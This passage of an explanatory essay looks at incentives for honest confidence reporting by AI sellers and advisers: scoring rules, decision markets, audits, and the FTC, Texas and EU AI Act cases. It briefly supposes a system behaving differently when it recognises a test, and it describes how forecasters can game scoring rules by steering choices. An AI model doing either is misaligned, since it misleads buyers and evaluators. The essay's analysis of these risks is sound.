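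Buyers can use a guarantee like this to judge a seller's confidence before they see any results. Suppose offering a $1 million guarantee brings a seller $200,000 in extra profit. A seller with a 5% chance of missing the target expects to pay out $50,000 and should make the offer, but one with a 50% chance expects to pay out $500,000 and shouldn't. Luck matters little at this scale, since it would typically shift the monthly rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. The seller can still protect itself by choosing which customers qualify and how to count resolutions. The guarantee also covers only Fin's average, so it doesn't reward flagging doubtful answers.

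Intercom offers to refund smaller customers up to $1 million of what they spent on Fin in the first 90 days. The customer decides whether the product was good enough, which avoids arguments about definitions but lets a satisfied customer ask for the money back. Intercom limits this by allowing only one refund per customer and requiring at least 250 paid conversations.

### Testing only the option the buyer chose

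Buyers often have to choose between options before they can see how any of them turns out, but sometimes they can still compare them. In the customs example, the shipment arrives on time or late whichever adviser the shop owner believes, so the owner can score both advisers. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a similar score that compares each recommendation with an outside result, whether or not the buyer followed it. With code, a buyer can often run both systems and test both results.

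The difficulty arises when the buyer's choice determines which result anyone can observe. Suppose a company asks an adviser how likely each of two repair methods is to work. The company uses the method with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast, under the quadratic rule. Method A has a 60% chance of working and method B has a 10% chance.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Method the company uses | Adviser's expected score |
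|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 10% (honest) | A | 0.76 |
| 5% (false) | 10% (honest) | B | 0.91 |

The adviser does better by steering the company to a method that nearly always fails, because its result is easier to predict. Nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false.

The quadratic rule is symmetric, meaning it gives as much credit for predicting a failure as for predicting a success. Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that no symmetric rule gives the right incentives when the buyer always picks the option with the highest forecast. *Beyond Self-Resolution* summarises their result.

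An asymmetric rule can solve the problem for a single adviser. The reward y − (q − y)², which Damani and colleagues used to train models, gives an honest adviser p² on average, or 0.36 for method A and 0.01 for method B. The adviser therefore wants the company to use A and to know its true chance of success. The menu of contracts works for the same reason, since a better chance of success always brings a higher expected profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer study rewards of this kind under the name "decision scoring rules", which in effect give the adviser a share in the buyer's success. The adviser still has no reason to be accurate about the rejected method, as long as it forecasts a lower chance of success for that method than for the chosen one.

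Competition between forecasters brings back the reward for overclaiming. In a decision market, forecasters take turns revising a shared forecast for each option. The market pays them for how much they improved the forecast for the option the buyer chose. Suppose the current forecast gives method A a 70% chance of success, which is correct, and method B 30%. A new forecaster knows that B's true chance is 60%. An honest revision would earn nothing, because the buyer would still use A. But if the forecaster claims 71% for B, the buyer switches to B, the worse method, and the forecaster expects to gain about 0.08 points, since 71% is closer to the truth than 30% was.

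Giving the forecasters a share in success doesn't help here, because the share cancels out when the market subtracts the previous forecast's score. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes more generally that always picking the best forecast can fail to reward honesty whatever scoring rule the market uses.

### Choosing at random, and other remedies

Chen and Kash (2011) restored the incentive for honesty by making the buyer's choice partly random. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes their model. The expert reports the probability of every outcome under every action. The buyer uses a rule fixed in advance to turn the report into a probability of choosing each action, then scores the report using the chosen action and its result. Honesty is strictly best only if every action has some chance of being chosen.

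*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) gives the scoring formula:

payment = ordinary score for the chosen action / probability of choosing that action

Suppose the company uses the method with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other method 5% of the time. When it uses the other method, that method's score is multiplied by 20. On average, the forecasts for both methods then carry the same weight, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing which one the company is likely to use. Reporting 60% for B now earns 0.09 on average, while claiming 71% earns 0.08.

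This requires the company to sometimes use a method it believes is worse. If A works 70% of the time and B 60%, using B in 5% of cases lowers the average success rate by half a percentage point. Payments also become more volatile. When the company uses B, the honest forecaster gains 6.6 points if B works and loses 5.4 if it doesn't, compared with 0.33 and 0.27 without the scaling. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that rarely chosen actions can expose the buyer to large losses for this reason. Forecasters must also trust the buyer to go through with a choice that looks bad.

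Some AI buyers could accept these drawbacks more easily than a hospital choosing surgery. A company that routes 10,000 routine requests a day could send 500 of them to systems other than its favourite. It would learn about systems it would otherwise stop testing, and an occasional weaker answer may not matter much.

Other remedies avoid random choices. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) scores experts against each other, so that one expert's gain is another's loss. If two experts know the same things, steering the company to the predictable method B gives neither an advantage. But an expert who knows something its rival doesn't can still gain by steering, as the forecaster in the market example did. *Proxy Forecasting* instead uses other people's reports in place of results that nobody can observe, so its accuracy depends on those reports.

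An adviser may also have a stake in the decision. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops payments that account for this. For example, if a sales agent earns a $50 commission whenever a customer upgrades, the customer's contract could deduct $50 from the agent's pay after an upgrade, leaving only the reward for accuracy. This works only if the customer knows how large the commission is.

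Some decisions remain hard to evaluate under any payment rule. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that, in one setting with two options, no score based only on the chosen option's result can reliably distinguish better-informed decision makers from less-informed ones.

### Public records and who pays for them

Most users can't negotiate a contract or run a decision market, but they could use a public record of how often a system's claims turn out to be right. An independent tester would ask each system the same questions, note its stated confidence, and publish a score once the answers were known. A system that overclaimed would lose sales, though its maker would not owe anyone compensation.

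The score has to use a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, because sellers can game expected calibration error. The tester has to choose the questions, because a seller could choose easy ones, and keep them secret until the test, because a seller could train on them. The tester can submit the questions through ordinary customer accounts in case the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

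Detecting a small calibration error takes many answers. Suppose a system says it is 90% sure every time. If it is right 85% of the time, a tester needs about 200 answers for the gap to be twice the typical error from luck. If it is right 88% of the time, the tester needs more than 1,000, which would cost at least $5,000 at $5 per checked answer. That is a lot for a single subscriber but very little if thousands of buyers can use the result.

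Each buyer would still prefer that someone else pay. Sellers have more reason to pay, but a seller that can choose its auditor will favour a lenient one, a problem familiar from competition among credit raters. A public body or industry fund could instead collect a levy from all sellers, perhaps in proportion to their sales, and assign auditors by lot. Sellers then couldn't dismiss an auditor for publishing a bad score. An auditor who hoped for a job or other business from the seller might still be lenient, so a second auditor would have to repeat some of the tests.

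Publishing every test result matters as well, because a developer that publishes only its best result benefits from the optimizer's curse. The average of ten independent tests, each typically off by 5 points, would typically be off by only 1.6 points, in either direction. Developers would have to register tests before running them, since otherwise they could delete a bad result without anyone else knowing. They could still run informal trials first and register only the tests they expected to pass, which is another reason to have outsiders choose the questions.

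### Law against false accuracy claims

Consumer protection law already requires some sellers to have evidence for what they advertise. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The FTC said the tool's model had been trained only to classify academic writing. Chris Mufarrige, who heads the agency's consumer protection bureau, said that misleading claims about AI make it harder for legitimate providers to reach consumers.

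Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, it may make claims about how well its AI detectors work only if the claims aren't misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. It had to email its customers about the settlement. It must also keep its test data, records of how it kept training data out of the tests, and any studies or complaints that contradict its claims.

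The order doesn't fine Workado, but each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088, so the deterrent is much stronger for a second offence than for a first. A company that expects only an order to stop may decide that an exaggerated claim is worth the risk. The order lets FTC staff pose as customers without notice, which helps them detect violations, but it doesn't require Workado to publish its tests.

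The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the FTC to require independent testing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted Workado to publish on its website how effective its tools were. The FTC declined in August 2025, saying that independent testing can be part of the evidence for a claim but that the order already protected consumers well enough.

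The Workado order is due to last until at least August 2045, although the FTC can reopen its orders. In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, partly because it judged that the order burdened innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* explains that under the government's July 2025 AI Action Plan, the agency had to review all its final orders. The FTC approved the Workado order after that plan was published, and when it set aside the Rytr order it said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

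Texas reached a similar settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company. According to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024), Pieces had advertised a "critical" or "severe" hallucination rate below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a tester would have to check about 300,000 outputs without finding any such errors. The result would also depend on what the company counted as "severe".

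The settlement included no civil penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. It was an assurance of voluntary compliance, and breaking such an assurance counts as initial evidence that a company has broken the law, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it denied any wrongdoing and believed its stated rate was accurate. The agreement lasts five years and should run until 2029, but the attorney general can end it early if Pieces asks.

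The European Union's AI Act requires the instructions for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to state the systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, as the European Commission's *Article 15* sets out. Sellers of these systems therefore can't offer only vague praise. But the article doesn't specifically require a calibration score, and sellers may be able to choose a flattering metric until common standards exist.

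This duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI covered by Annex I, which lists existing EU product laws, artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a deadline of 2 August 2028.

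### Why a confident tone is harder to regulate

A company that advertises a figure such as 98% makes the same claim to every customer, and a regulator can test it. It is much harder to judge a system's answer of "Yes, it will" when one shop owner asks whether a shipment will arrive on time. The shipment may be late even though the system had good reason to be sure, so a regulator would need many similar answers to show a pattern of overclaiming. The regulator would also have to decide how much confidence "yes" or "definitely" implies, which can vary with the question and the language.

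In the United States, rules about tone would also raise free-speech objections. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which companies could be deceiving consumers if they distorted their AI systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts this focus on outputs with the agency's earlier focus on claims about capabilities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it would violate the First Amendment by making the agency a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. A rule against unjustified confidence would probably meet the same objection, because officials would have to decide how sure an answer should have sounded.

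A drawback of focusing on advertised figures is that sellers can replace precise claims with untestable praise. Such praise swayed Wang's AI buyers about as much as real specifications did.

Sellers could make a system's tone testable by stating what it means, for example that when the system says "definitely", it is right 95% of the time. A regulator could then treat that figure like Workado's 98%, and an independent tester could check it against the system's "definitely" answers. Few sellers are likely to volunteer such a figure if rivals can stay silent, but a large buyer could require one from every bidder and write a refund into the contract if the figure proves false.
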